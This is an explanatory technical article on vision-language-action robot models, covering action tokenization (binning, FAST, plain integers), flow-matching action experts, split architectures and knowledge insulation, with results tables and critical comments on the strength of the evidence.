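# Vision-language-action models for robots: design, imitation pre-training and the reward signals used after it

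## What a vision-language-action model is and how it is trained

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most developers start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model extended to take images as well as text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope that what the VLM learned from the web about objects, words and pictures will carry over to the robot, since there is far less robot data than web text. Most VLAs do manipulation, which means picking up, folding, sorting and packing things. Some also steer wheeled robots or humanoids.

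The network first learns to imitate demonstrations, which a person usually records by steering the robot remotely. Developers may then refine it on better demonstrations, or let it practise and reinforce the attempts that go well. This kind of practice has greatly improved language models. How much it can improve robots depends largely on where the reward comes from, and success is harder to judge in a task like folding a shirt than in arithmetic.

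### One step of control

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the startup Physical Intelligence. One of the robots it runs on has two arms and three cameras, one at the base and one on each wrist. Each time it runs, the model takes in the three images, an instruction such as "pick up the napkin", and 14 numbers for the robot's position (six joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm). It outputs the next 50 actions, each also 14 numbers, which make up one second of movement at 50 actions per second.

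On a consumer graphics card, the computation takes 73 milliseconds: 14 to encode the images, 32 to process the images and the instruction together, and 27 to generate the actions. The robot then carries out the first 25 actions, which takes half a second, before taking new pictures and repeating the cycle. It does not check the cameras during that half second, so if the napkin slips out of the gripper early on, the robot cannot correct for it until the next cycle.

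A short sequence of actions predicted in one pass is an *action chunk*, and the function that chooses actions from observations is a *policy*. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, take over from earlier papers, the policy is

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $t$ is the present time step, $\pi$ is the policy, and $A_t$ is the action chunk, a list of $H$ actions starting with the present action $a_t$ (for π0, $H$ is 50). The observation $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's joint positions $q_t$. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of each possible chunk given the current observation. The policy is a distribution because a task rarely has only one right movement. For example, a hand can go round a mug on either side.

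Predicting a chunk of actions instead of a single action reduces compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes over a long task. The observation in the formula covers only the present. Most VLAs keep no record of earlier images, as Kadam and Parsa point out, so if a task depends on whether the robot has already salted the soup, the current image must show whether it has.

### Tokens, transformers and imitation

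The network inside a VLA is nearly always a transformer, the design also used in large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*. In a language model, each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A VLM adds image tokens, each describing a patch of the picture, and a VLA adds robot positions and actions. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, more from some than from others. Attention can therefore combine the word "napkin" in the instruction with the image patch that shows the napkin.

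Language models get most of their knowledge from *next-token prediction*. Given the first part of a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the one that comes next. Training compares this with the token that really did come next and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often billions of them) so that this token becomes more probable. Written as a quantity to make small, for a text of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and a network with parameters $\theta$:

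$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

*Imitation learning*, or behaviour cloning, does the same with a demonstration. At each recorded moment the network assigns probabilities to possible actions, and training raises the probability of the action that the demonstrator took:

$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The two formulas have the same shape, and this is the most solid part of the parallel between VLAs and language models. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, note in an appendix that the next-token objective they trained with corresponds to the behaviour cloning loss in robot learning. Once somebody writes robot actions as tokens, the machinery for training a language model will train a robot policy with hardly a change. (π0 and many later models use a different loss, suited to continuous numbers,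 but they still imitate.)

The second formula measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrator at each moment. No term in it depends on the outcome, such as whether the shirt ended up folded.

### Reward, value and advantage

*Reinforcement learning* trains the policy on the outcomes of its own attempts at a task. For each attempt, called a rollout or an episode, the policy receives a *reward*, a number that rates the attempt or a step of it. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more probable and the others less so. This requires no demonstrator, at least in principle, and the policy can outperform the people it first imitated.

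The simplest reward is a single number at the end: 1 if the robot did what the instruction asked, 0 if not. It leaves a problem of credit. An attempt at putting a cup in a bin may involve several hundred actions, of which one careless movement of the wrist caused the failure, and a lone 0 at the end does not single it out. Most algorithms therefore use a *value function* $V(o_t)$, a second model that predicts the total reward still to come from the present situation. The *advantage* is the difference between what happened and what the value function predicted:

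$$\text{advantage}_t = R_t - V(o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards. Suppose the policy, from a certain position beside the cup, succeeds 60 times in 100. The value there is 0.6. An attempt that succeeds from this position has an advantage of +0.4, and one that fails has −0.6. If the cup already hangs over the bin and the value is 0.98, success earns almost nothing, as it should, because nearly anything the robot did next would have worked. A good value function can also score the middle of an attempt. If a firm grasp lifts the value from 0.6 to 0.9, that grasp was worth 0.3, whatever happens afterwards.

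All of this requires a person or a system to assign the reward of 1 or 0. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, defined their goal as a policy that maximises the average of this same reward, but they trained by behaviour cloning on a dataset of only successful episodes. In effect, they used the reward to decide which demonstrations to include.

### From RT-1 to RT-2

RT-1 (Robotics Transformer 1) was Google's attempt to improve robot control by training on a large, varied dataset, an approach that had already worked for text and images. Over 17 months, people used a fleet of 13 robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations, mostly in real and mock-up office kitchens. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, such as picking up a can, opening a drawer or standing a bottle upright. The network had only 35 million parameters because it had to issue three commands a second.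 In Google's own tests, it carried out instructions from its training set 97% of the time. But it had little to draw on beyond these demonstrations except an image encoder and a sentence encoder that other researchers had trained earlier.

RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" in July 2023. Brohan and colleagues took existing vision-language models (VLMs) with up to 55 billion parameters, wrote the robot's actions as strings of text tokens, and continued training the models on a mixture of RT-1's demonstrations and the VLMs' original web data. They built one version on PaLI-X and another on PaLM-E, then tested both against RT-1 on real robots.

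| Success rate (%) | RT-1 (35M) | RT-2 on PaLI-X (55B) | RT-2 on PaLM-E (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the training set | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Symbols ("push coke can on top of heart") | 16 | 82 | 36 |
| Reasoning (sums, logos, colours, other languages) | 16 | 46 | 43 |
| Recognising people | 20 | 53 | 43 |

On familiar instructions the web knowledge made no difference at all. The gap opens only where the robot data runs out.

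In the best-known of these tests, described in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), a robot was shown a can of Coca-Cola on a counter and framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. It was told to move the can to Taylor Swift, and it did. No demonstration had included her, so the robot must have learned to link her name to her face from the web data, and how to move the can from the robot data. Karol Hausman, who was on the team, told an interviewer that this was when they saw the idea could work.

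The RT-2 results are convincing evidence that such transfer is possible, but they are a weak measurement of how well it works. The celebrity test had three instructions, each run five times, so the scores of 53% and 33% for the two RT-2 models and 20% for RT-1 represent eight, five and three successes out of fifteen. A robot that always completed the movement but picked a photograph at random would average five. The symbol tests are stronger evidence because they used ten instructions and fifty runs per model, and the PaLI-X version of RT-2 scored far higher than the other models on them.

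RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, so its better results could come from its size as well as its web pre-training. Another experiment in the same paper helps separate the two. A 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on robot data had a 9% success rate with new objects, backgrounds and rooms, while the same model initialized with the VLM's weights reached 42%. Size alone therefore did not help, and may have hurt with so few demonstrations. Keeping web data in the mixture during robot training added another 2 points at this size and 11 points at 55 billion parameters, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting less of what it learned in pre-training.

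Brohan and colleagues report that training on web data did not teach RT-2 new physical skills, though the model could apply the skills in its robot data in new ways. It could not wipe with a towel or fold one, because nobody had demonstrated either, and it did poorly at grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle.

VLAs have since become a standard way to control robots. According to the engineering newsletter Construction Physics, Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use them. Some models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are open for anyone to download, while others are closed and only their makers can examine them. Nvidia's GR00T models are open, but Kadam and Parsa observe that Nvidia documents the later versions only in release notes, so outsiders cannot properly check their data and evaluations. Much of the public evidence comes from companies' own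 demonstrations rather than independent tests, and Construction Physics recommends taking these demonstrations with "a large grain of salt".

### The comparison with language models

A language model trained only to predict the next token does not reliably do what a user asks, because predicting the text of a web page is a different objective from following an instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described what became the field's standard remedy. The researchers started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model from OpenAI, and hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally,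 they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers have since added a second source of reward for questions with checkable answers. A program compares the result of a calculation with the known solution, or tests the code that the model wrote. These checks are easy to run and do not depend on anyone's taste.

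Black and colleagues say their recipe for π0 mirrors this division into pre-training and *post-training*, which covers all training after the broad first stage. They pre-trained the model on about 10,000 hours of varied robot data, then fine-tuned it for each task on a smaller, carefully chosen set, ranging from 5 hours for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest. They reason that the varied data contains mistakes and recoveries, while the chosen data shows how to do the task fluently.

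But the parallel extends only to imitation, which is how π0 learns in both of its training stages. These stages correspond to GPT-3's pre-training and the later fine-tuning on contractors' written examples. π0 has no counterpart to the rankings, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. In their survey, Kadam and Parsa describe fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target robot as still the default form of post-training, and say that reinforcement learning from deployed robots has only recently become practical at scale.

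Robots lack a reward signal of their own. A contractor can read a written answer in a minute, and a program can often check it faster. To judge a robot's attempt, somebody has to write a standard and then inspect the state the robot left behind. To evaluate π0, Black and colleagues wrote a separate scoring scheme for each task. Folding a towel was worth three points, one for each of two folds and one for neatness. Such a scheme is practical for ten trials of a finished policy, but reinforcement learning would need every attempt the robot learns from to be judged the same way, including for neatness.

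## Robot actions written as language-model tokens

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a robot needs numbers, such as how many millimetres to move its hand or how far to open its gripper. The most direct way to connect them is to divide the range of each number into small intervals, called bins, and assign a token to each bin. RT-2 and many later VLAs use this method. It keeps a VLA as similar as possible to a language model, and it works well as long as the robot needs only a few commands a second.

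### Binning, step by step

RT-2's robot takes eight numbers at each step: a flag that ends the attempt, three for how far the hand should move, three for how far it should turn, and one for the gripper opening. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each number except the flag into 256 equal bins and replaced each value with its bin number. One action, for example, is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

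Suppose the hand can move up to 5 cm either way along an axis. Dividing this 10 cm range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.4 mm wide. If the robot moves to the middle of the chosen bin, the rounding error is at most 0.2 mm, which hardly matters for picking up a can.

Each bin then needs a token. One of RT-2's two base models, PaLI-X, already had a separate token for every integer up to 1000, so the researchers used those. The other, PaLM-E, did not, so they reassigned its 256 least common tokens to the bins. They presented each moment of a demonstration as a question about a picture, asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, with the string of numbers as the answer. When the model controls a robot, the software restricts it to action tokens, so it cannot reply with a word.

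Training uses the same next-token loss as a language model, called cross-entropy, here summed over an action's tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(u_i \mid o_t, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

The model gives every bin a probability, so it can assign high probability to passing a mug on either side, whereas a model trained to output a single average movement would steer into the mug. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so the model can output a hand rotation that suits the direction it has just output.

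However, the loss ignores the distance between bins. If the demonstrator's movement fell in bin 128, it penalises a prediction of bin 129 as much as a prediction of bin 5, although the first is off by 0.4 mm and the second by nearly 5 cm. The network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar movements.

*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) used the same method with a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Its bins cover only the values between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. RT-2's bins span the full range, so a single faulty recording that widened the range from 10 cm to 1 m would make every bin ten times coarser. The researchers trained OpenVLA for 27 passes over 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many robots, whereas language models are usually trained for only one or two passes over their data. OpenVLA's success rate over 29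 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on pooled robot data. RT-2-X still did better on instructions that required knowledge from the web, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its larger web pre-training and to the web data in its robot training.

### Why these models ran at a few hertz

A language model generates tokens one at a time, and each requires another pass through the model. OpenVLA needs seven tokens for one action and produces about six actions a second (6 Hz) on a consumer graphics card. That is roughly 42 tokens a second, or 24 milliseconds per token, including a share of the image-processing time. The largest RT-2 model, which ran on a cluster of Google's AI chips and sent actions to the robot over a network, produced one to three actions a second. A 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

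This was enough for robots whose demonstrations were recorded at a similar pace. But π0's two-armed robot takes 14 numbers 50 times a second. With one token per number, one second of movement requires 700 tokens, which would take about 17 seconds to generate at OpenVLA's pace.

Delay can lower a policy's success rate even if its predictions are as good as before. Kim and colleagues stored OpenVLA's parameters with 8 bits each instead of 16 to save memory. On their graphics card this slowed the model to 1.2 actions a second, on a robot whose demonstrations ran at 5, and success fell from 71% to 58%. A 4-bit version ran at 3 actions a second and succeeded 72% of the time. Both versions predicted recorded actions about as accurately as the original, so the researchers attribute the 8-bit version's lower success to its speed. Unlike a chatbot's answer, a robot's action can become wrong while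 the model computes it, because objects may have moved.

### FAST: compressing the chunk first

High control rates also make training harder. Suppose the actions are target positions and the hand moves at 1 cm a second. At 50 commands a second, it travels 0.2 mm between commands, which is half a bin in the example above. About half the tokens repeat the previous one for the same axis, and the rest differ by one. A network can get a low loss by copying the previous token, almost without using the camera images, and it learns little about where the hand should go.

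*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a toy problem. A small transformer had to draw a smooth curve through four given points by outputting binned values. The researchers kept the curves the same and changed only the sampling rate, from 25 to 800 values per curve. The error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network repeated its first value across the whole curve.

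Their remedy, FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization), compresses the whole chunk before the model learns to predict it. It starts with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use. For one dimension of a chunk with $H$ actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$, the transform computes, up to a scale factor,

$$C_k = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} a_j \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (j + \tfrac{1}{2})}{H}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, H-1$$

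$C_0$ captures the average position, $C_1$ a slow drift from one end of the chunk to the other, and higher coefficients capture faster wiggles. A joint that holds still for a second gives 50 identical bin numbers but at most one nonzero coefficient, and a smooth reach needs a few nonzero coefficients.

FAST then multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into zeros. It lists the low-frequency coefficients of all dimensions first, because Pertsch and colleagues found that the robot moved more steadily when the model predicted the overall shape of the movement before the details. Finally, it merges combinations that often occur together, including runs of zeros, into single tokens using byte-pair encoding, the method many language models use to build words out of letters. The steps can be reversed to recover the movement, except for the information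 lost in rounding.

| Dataset, one second of movement | Numbers per action | Actions per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding a shirt (two arms) | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Except at the lowest command rate, FAST uses just under 30 tokens per arm per second, regardless of how often the robot takes commands. In the researchers' tests on real robots, policies trained on FAST tokens learned to clear a table and fold a shirt, while policies trained on binned actions made no progress on either task.

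FAST also offers a better explanation for OpenVLA's trouble with DROID, a large and varied dataset. The OpenVLA team added DROID to their training mixture but dropped it because the model kept predicting its actions badly. They suspected that the dataset was too varied for a model of that size or for the small share of the mixture they had given it. FAST instead attributes the problem to the combination of binning and DROID's higher control rate. Pertsch and colleagues trained a policy on DROID that could do simple tasks in rooms it had never seen.

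Physical Intelligence also trained its π0 model to output FAST tokens, using the same 10,000 hours of robot data as the original, which generates continuous numbers. In the company's own comparisons, the two versions performed about equally well, but the token version needed only a fifth of the computing time to train. The token version also followed instructions more closely in tests with DROID, though the researchers leave open why.

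The token version takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, compared with 100 for the original. It is slower because it generates 30 to 60 tokens in sequence with a 2-billion-parameter network, whereas the original takes ten steps with a 300-million-parameter part of the model. Pertsch and colleagues saw no harm from the delay on tasks where objects stay put, but say that fast-moving tasks would need faster inference.

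Later tokenizers target these remaining weaknesses. *FASTer* (2025) replaces the fixed cosine transform with a learned compressor and generates tokens in blocks rather than one at a time. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokenizer to preserve physical order, to address the problem that cross-entropy does not distinguish small action errors from large ones.

### VLA-0: plain numbers

A language model that can already write digits may not need action tokens. *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) leaves the vocabulary and architecture of a 3-billion-parameter VLM unchanged. It scales every action to a whole number, typically between 0 and 1000, and prompts the model to write the chunk of actions as integers separated by spaces. RT-2 had earlier tried a similar method on a small scale, using pairs of integers from −10 to 10 to push objects around in a simulator.

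Two additions improved VLA-0's performance. During training, Goyal and colleagues hide random characters of the answer so that the model has to use the image and cannot just continue the sequence of numbers. FAST addresses the same copying problem by compression. When the model runs in simulation, it predicts overlapping chunks of actions, and they average the predictions for each moment. The success rate fell by about 1 point without the masking and by 2 to 3 points without the averaging.

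On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that many VLA developers use for comparison, VLA-0 succeeded 94.7% of the time without any broad robot pre-training. That is the best score among models trained only on LIBERO's own demonstrations. π0, which did have broad robot pre-training, scored 94.2%, but with 2,000 attempts per model, a half-point difference could be due to chance. OpenVLA scored 76.5%.

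VLA-0's lead over OpenVLA probably has little to do with how finely each model divides its actions. When Goyal and colleagues reduced VLA-0's range to 250 values, about as coarse as OpenVLA's bins, it still scored 93.2%. Similarly, a table in *dVLA* (2025) lists two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a later recipe for fine-tuning OpenVLA, at 95.5% with discrete actions and 95.4% with continuous ones. VLA-0 also has a newer VLM, a second camera and action chunks, any of which could explain more of its lead than action resolution does.

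On a real, low-cost robot arm, VLA-0 beat SmolVLA by an average of 12.5 points across four tasks. SmolVLA is a small model pre-trained on data from that kind of arm. VLA-0 ran at only 4 Hz on a fast graphics card, and Goyal and colleagues had not yet tested it with large-scale robot data. In September 2026, *ICI-VLA* (2026) still described the approach as underexplored.

### Writing a plan before moving

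A model that writes actions as tokens can also write ordinary words before them. Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Brohan and colleagues tried a simple version with RT-2 by adding a short plan to the training examples, so that the instruction "I'm hungry" was followed by a plan to pick up a chocolate bar and then by the eight action numbers. They showed examples of this working but did not measure how much it helped.

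Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a version of OpenVLA to write out its reasoning before each action. The model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask, chooses a simple movement such as "move left", and gives the pixel positions of the gripper and objects in the image. The training data contained 2.5 million moments, too many to annotate by hand, so the researchers generated the reasoning text over seven days with object detectors and Google's Gemini model. They compared the model with OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations, in 314 trials per model, many with unfamiliar objects or instructions.

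| Success rate (%) | Familiar camera view | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no reasoning | 44 | 30 |
| RT-2-X, no reasoning | 47 | 48 |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| Full reasoning, with positions in the image | 66 | 64 |

Subtasks alone, the kind of reasoning closest to a language model's, helped little from the familiar view. Most of the gain from that view came from making the model locate things before acting. The robot data was the same, but the full version also learned from millions of labels from other models, so the figures combine the benefit of writing out steps with the benefit of the extra labels. Reasoning did not help on every task, and success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30% from the familiar view.

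The written steps also let people see and correct some errors. In one failed attempt, the model had labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and reached for it. When a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", which ChatGPT used to revise the model's reasoning, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the model's actions can still differ from its written plan.

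Writing all this text slows the model down. It generates about 350 tokens per action instead of 7, which would take several seconds at OpenVLA's speed. In a small test, keeping the plan fixed for five steps made the model 24% faster with no loss of success.

π0.5, a successor to π0 that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, therefore writes less and does so less often. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, have the model write a short subtask $s_t$, such as "pick up the plate", and then generate movements for it:

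$$\pi(A_t, s_t \mid o_t) = \pi(A_t \mid I_t, q_t, s_t)\;\pi(s_t \mid o_t)$$

The part of the model that picks the subtask and the part that moves the arms both receive the images $I_t$ and joint positions $q_t$, but only the first receives the original instruction. The second therefore can't check whether the subtask is right. To train the model to choose subtasks well, people labelled the subtasks in recorded demonstrations and also steered a trained robot through chores with written commands, one subtask at a time.

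In mock homes, π0.5 clearly outperformed a version of π0 trained on the same robot data but without subtask labels or web data. The two models also differed in their training procedure, so this comparison does not show how much the subtasks contributed. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also alternates between reasoning in words and acting, according to Kadam and Parsa.

### Keeping the tools, avoiding the wait

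Developers who represent robot actions as tokens can reuse software written for language models almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA, a common method for adapting language models that trains a small set of added parameters. This required training only 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and the resulting model succeeded about as often (68% of the time, compared with 70% for full fine-tuning). Training took 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor.

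The design also gives the exact probability of a whole token sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many reinforcement learning methods need this probability to make a successful action more likely.

Action tokens are slow to generate at run time, and π0.5 shows one way around this. Black and colleagues first trained the model on FAST tokens for 280,000 steps, which is quick and stable. They then added a smaller component that generates a whole chunk of continuous numbers at once by flow matching, and trained both together for another 80,000 steps. On the robot, the model writes its subtask as text and the new component generates the movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift from action tokens to continuous generation, and Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in the most advanced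 systems.

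## Continuous action generators and split architectures

VLAs that generate continuous movement take in images and instructions the way a language model does, but they output a whole chunk of action values at a time. π0 processes the inputs and generates the actions in one network.

### π0's action expert

π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters. Black and colleagues added an *action expert*, a second set of 300 million weights that start from random values. Image and text tokens pass through the VLM's weights, while joint positions and actions pass through the action expert's. The two sets meet only in the attention layers, where an action token can take in information from any image patch or word.

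The 50 action tokens attend to everything, including one another, but the image and text tokens do not attend to the joint positions or the actions. This keeps the VLM's input close to its pre-training data. The VLM's results also stay the same while the action expert refines the chunk, so the computer saves time by running the VLM once, storing the results and then running only the small expert ten times.

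### From noise to a chunk

Flow matching trains the action expert to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk $A_t$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t^\tau = \tau A_t + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. The expert receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation, and predicts the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over examples, noise and values of $\tau$:

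$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A_t^\tau, o_t, \tau) - (A_t - \epsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. (Black and colleagues print the last difference the other way round, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions.)

To produce a movement, the model starts from fresh noise $A_t^0$ and repeatedly takes a small step $\delta$ in the predicted direction:

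$$A_t^{\tau+\delta} = A_t^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A_t^\tau, o_t, \tau)$$

π0 uses $\delta = 0.1$, so it reaches a finished chunk in ten steps. All 50 actions take shape together, and none has to wait for the one before it.

Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, trains a network to remove noise little by little, and flow matching is a variant of it. Diffusion Policy applied diffusion to robot control in 2023, and Kadam and Parsa cite an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. Neither diffusion nor flow matching directly gives the probability of the action chunk it produces, whereas models that output action tokens do.

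### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose a box stands in the way of the robot's hand, and half the demonstrators passed 10 cm to the left of its centre while the other half passed 10 cm to the right. A network that outputs a single number and is trained to minimise squared error will learn to predict the middle, which sends the hand into the box. Predicting the centre is always 10 cm off, so the squared error is 100. Predicting either side is exactly right half the time and 20 cm off the other half, so the average squared error is 200.

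Flow matching also minimises a squared error, but its network receives the noisy mixture as an input, and the mixture contains a hint about which side the demonstrator took. The best possible prediction is the average of the demonstrations that could have produced this mixture (weighted by how likely each is), minus the mixture itself, divided by the remaining $1-\tau$. With noise that has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a random start 5 cm to the right, ten steps of this ideal prediction give:

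| $\tau$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position (cm) | +5.0 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +4.0 | +6.9 | +10.0 |

At the start the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about which side the demonstration took, so the prediction points to the middle. By $\tau = 0.6$, demonstrations on the right produce mixtures around +6 cm and those on the left around −6 cm, with a spread of 4 cm. A value of +4 cm almost certainly comes from a demonstration on the right, and the remaining steps lead there. A start 5 cm to the left ends at −10 cm in the same way. The initial noise determines which side the hand takes, and the hand clears the box on either side.

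The early steps, where the mixture is mostly noise, matter more for robots than for images. A camera view narrows down the right movement much more than a caption narrows down a picture, so even the average action is hard to predict. Black and colleagues therefore trained π0 more often on the noisier mixtures.

They also tried averaging the overlapping predictions of successive chunks, but this hurt performance. Similar averaging helped VLA-0 on LIBERO, possibly because LIBERO's demonstrations rarely solve a task in more than one way.

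It is less clear how much of π0's success comes from flow matching. In 10 trials on each of five tasks, π0 outperformed an OpenVLA model that Black and colleagues had trained on the same data, even when they stopped π0's training at 160,000 steps instead of 700,000. But OpenVLA predicted one action at a time, so the comparison also measures the benefit of predicting actions in chunks. Tokens can also represent both sides of the box. The version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens later performed about as well as the original, which leaves speed as the clearest advantage of flow matching.

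### Separate modules and separate models

*GR00T N1* (2025) describes Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, which has two networks. A VLM called System 2 interprets the images and the instruction, and an action module called System 1 turns the VLM's features into movement by removing noise in steps. The VLM has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. It runs 10 times a second, while the robot receives 120 actions a second.

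GR00T differs from π0 less than the names suggest, since developers train the VLM and the action module together in both. Kadam and Parsa distinguish the two designs by how these parts connect: π0's action expert attends to the VLM's tokens in every layer, while GR00T's VLM passes its features to the action module once. They note that another survey puts both designs in one category.

The split allows the two parts to run on different machines. In Gemini Robotics, Google keeps the VLM in a data centre and puts a smaller action decoder on the robot. The VLM responds in under 160 milliseconds and the whole loop takes about 250 milliseconds, but the robot still executes 50 commands a second. Google has not published how it connects or trains the two parts, according to Kadam and Parsa.

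*Hi Robot* (2025) uses a separate model for each level. A VLM interprets the user's open-ended requests and mid-task corrections and writes short subtasks in plain language, which a separately trained π0 model carries out. π0.5 makes the same division inside one network. With two models, developers can run the upper one more slowly or give it a memory without delaying the controller. In MemER, for example, the upper model is a VLM that runs about once a second and selects which past images to keep.

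A hierarchy helps only if the lower model follows its instructions. Black and colleagues tested this with π0 on clearing a table, setting a table and packing groceries. They compared a single overall command with step-by-step commands, about 30 for one table. Step-by-step commands from a human expert improved π0's results considerably, and those from a VLM improved them less. A smaller model that was not initialized from a VLM followed language poorly and gained nothing overall from the expert's commands.

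### Direct regression

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a recipe that adapts the trained OpenVLA model to produce continuous actions without discrete action tokens or added noise. The model receives one empty slot for each number in the action chunk and fills them all in one pass. A small added network converts the results into continuous values. Training minimises the L1 loss, which is the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions.

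On the LIBERO benchmark, the average success rate rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, higher than π0's, and the model produced actions 26 times faster. Kim and colleagues report that continuous values worked better than discrete ones, although the table in *dVLA* shows a difference of only 0.1 points between the two versions. The other changes, especially predicting 8 actions at a time, probably explain more of the gain.

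The median of the demonstrated actions minimises L1 loss, whereas the mean minimises squared error. If 60% of the demonstrators pass the box on the right, the best prediction under L1 is +10 cm and the hand gets past. If they split evenly, every position from −10 to +10 cm has the same loss, including the middle of the box. Regression therefore works when the demonstrations mostly agree, but it can never learn both routes.

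LIBERO may suit it for this reason, as each group of 10 tasks has only 500 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues found that regression matched diffusion in success rate, while their diffusion version needed 50 passes for each chunk. They also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT for a real two-armed robot that folds clothes and scoops food, where it beat π0 and other policies by up to 15 percentage points on average. They added a component here that feeds the instruction into the image processing, because with several cameras the policy tended to follow visual cues and ignore the instruction.

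Physical Intelligence obtained a different result when it trained a similar model on its own, larger dataset. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that parallel regression was fast and followed instructions well, but had the lowest overall score on clearing a table among the methods they compared. They left out the added language component and were testing a competitor to their own method. Even so, both results fit Kadam and Parsa's view that regression suits narrow fine-tuning.

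### Protecting what the VLM has learned

Training computes gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. In π0, gradients from the action expert pass through the attention layers into the VLM. The expert's parameters start at random values, so its early gradients contain little useful information about the task. Driess and colleagues argue that these gradients damage what the VLM learned from the web. In one of their examples, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

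Freezing the VLM would protect its pre-trained weights completely, but PaliGemma had been trained on web images, not robot data. When Driess and colleagues froze PaliGemma, performance fell as low as 0%.

*Knowledge insulation* trains the VLM and the action expert at the same time with separate training signals. The VLM learns to predict FAST tokens for the robot's movements and continues to train on web images and text. The action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. It can use the VLM's features, but its gradients do not flow back into the VLM. The continuous actions and the FAST tokens cannot attend to each other, because each encodes the movement that the other is used to teach. On the robot, the model skips the FAST tokens and only the action expert generates movement.

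This made training much faster. On clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score. Each step of the new method takes about 20% more computation, but it needs so many fewer steps that the total is still much lower. The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0, and did best at putting household items in a drawer in rooms that were new to it.

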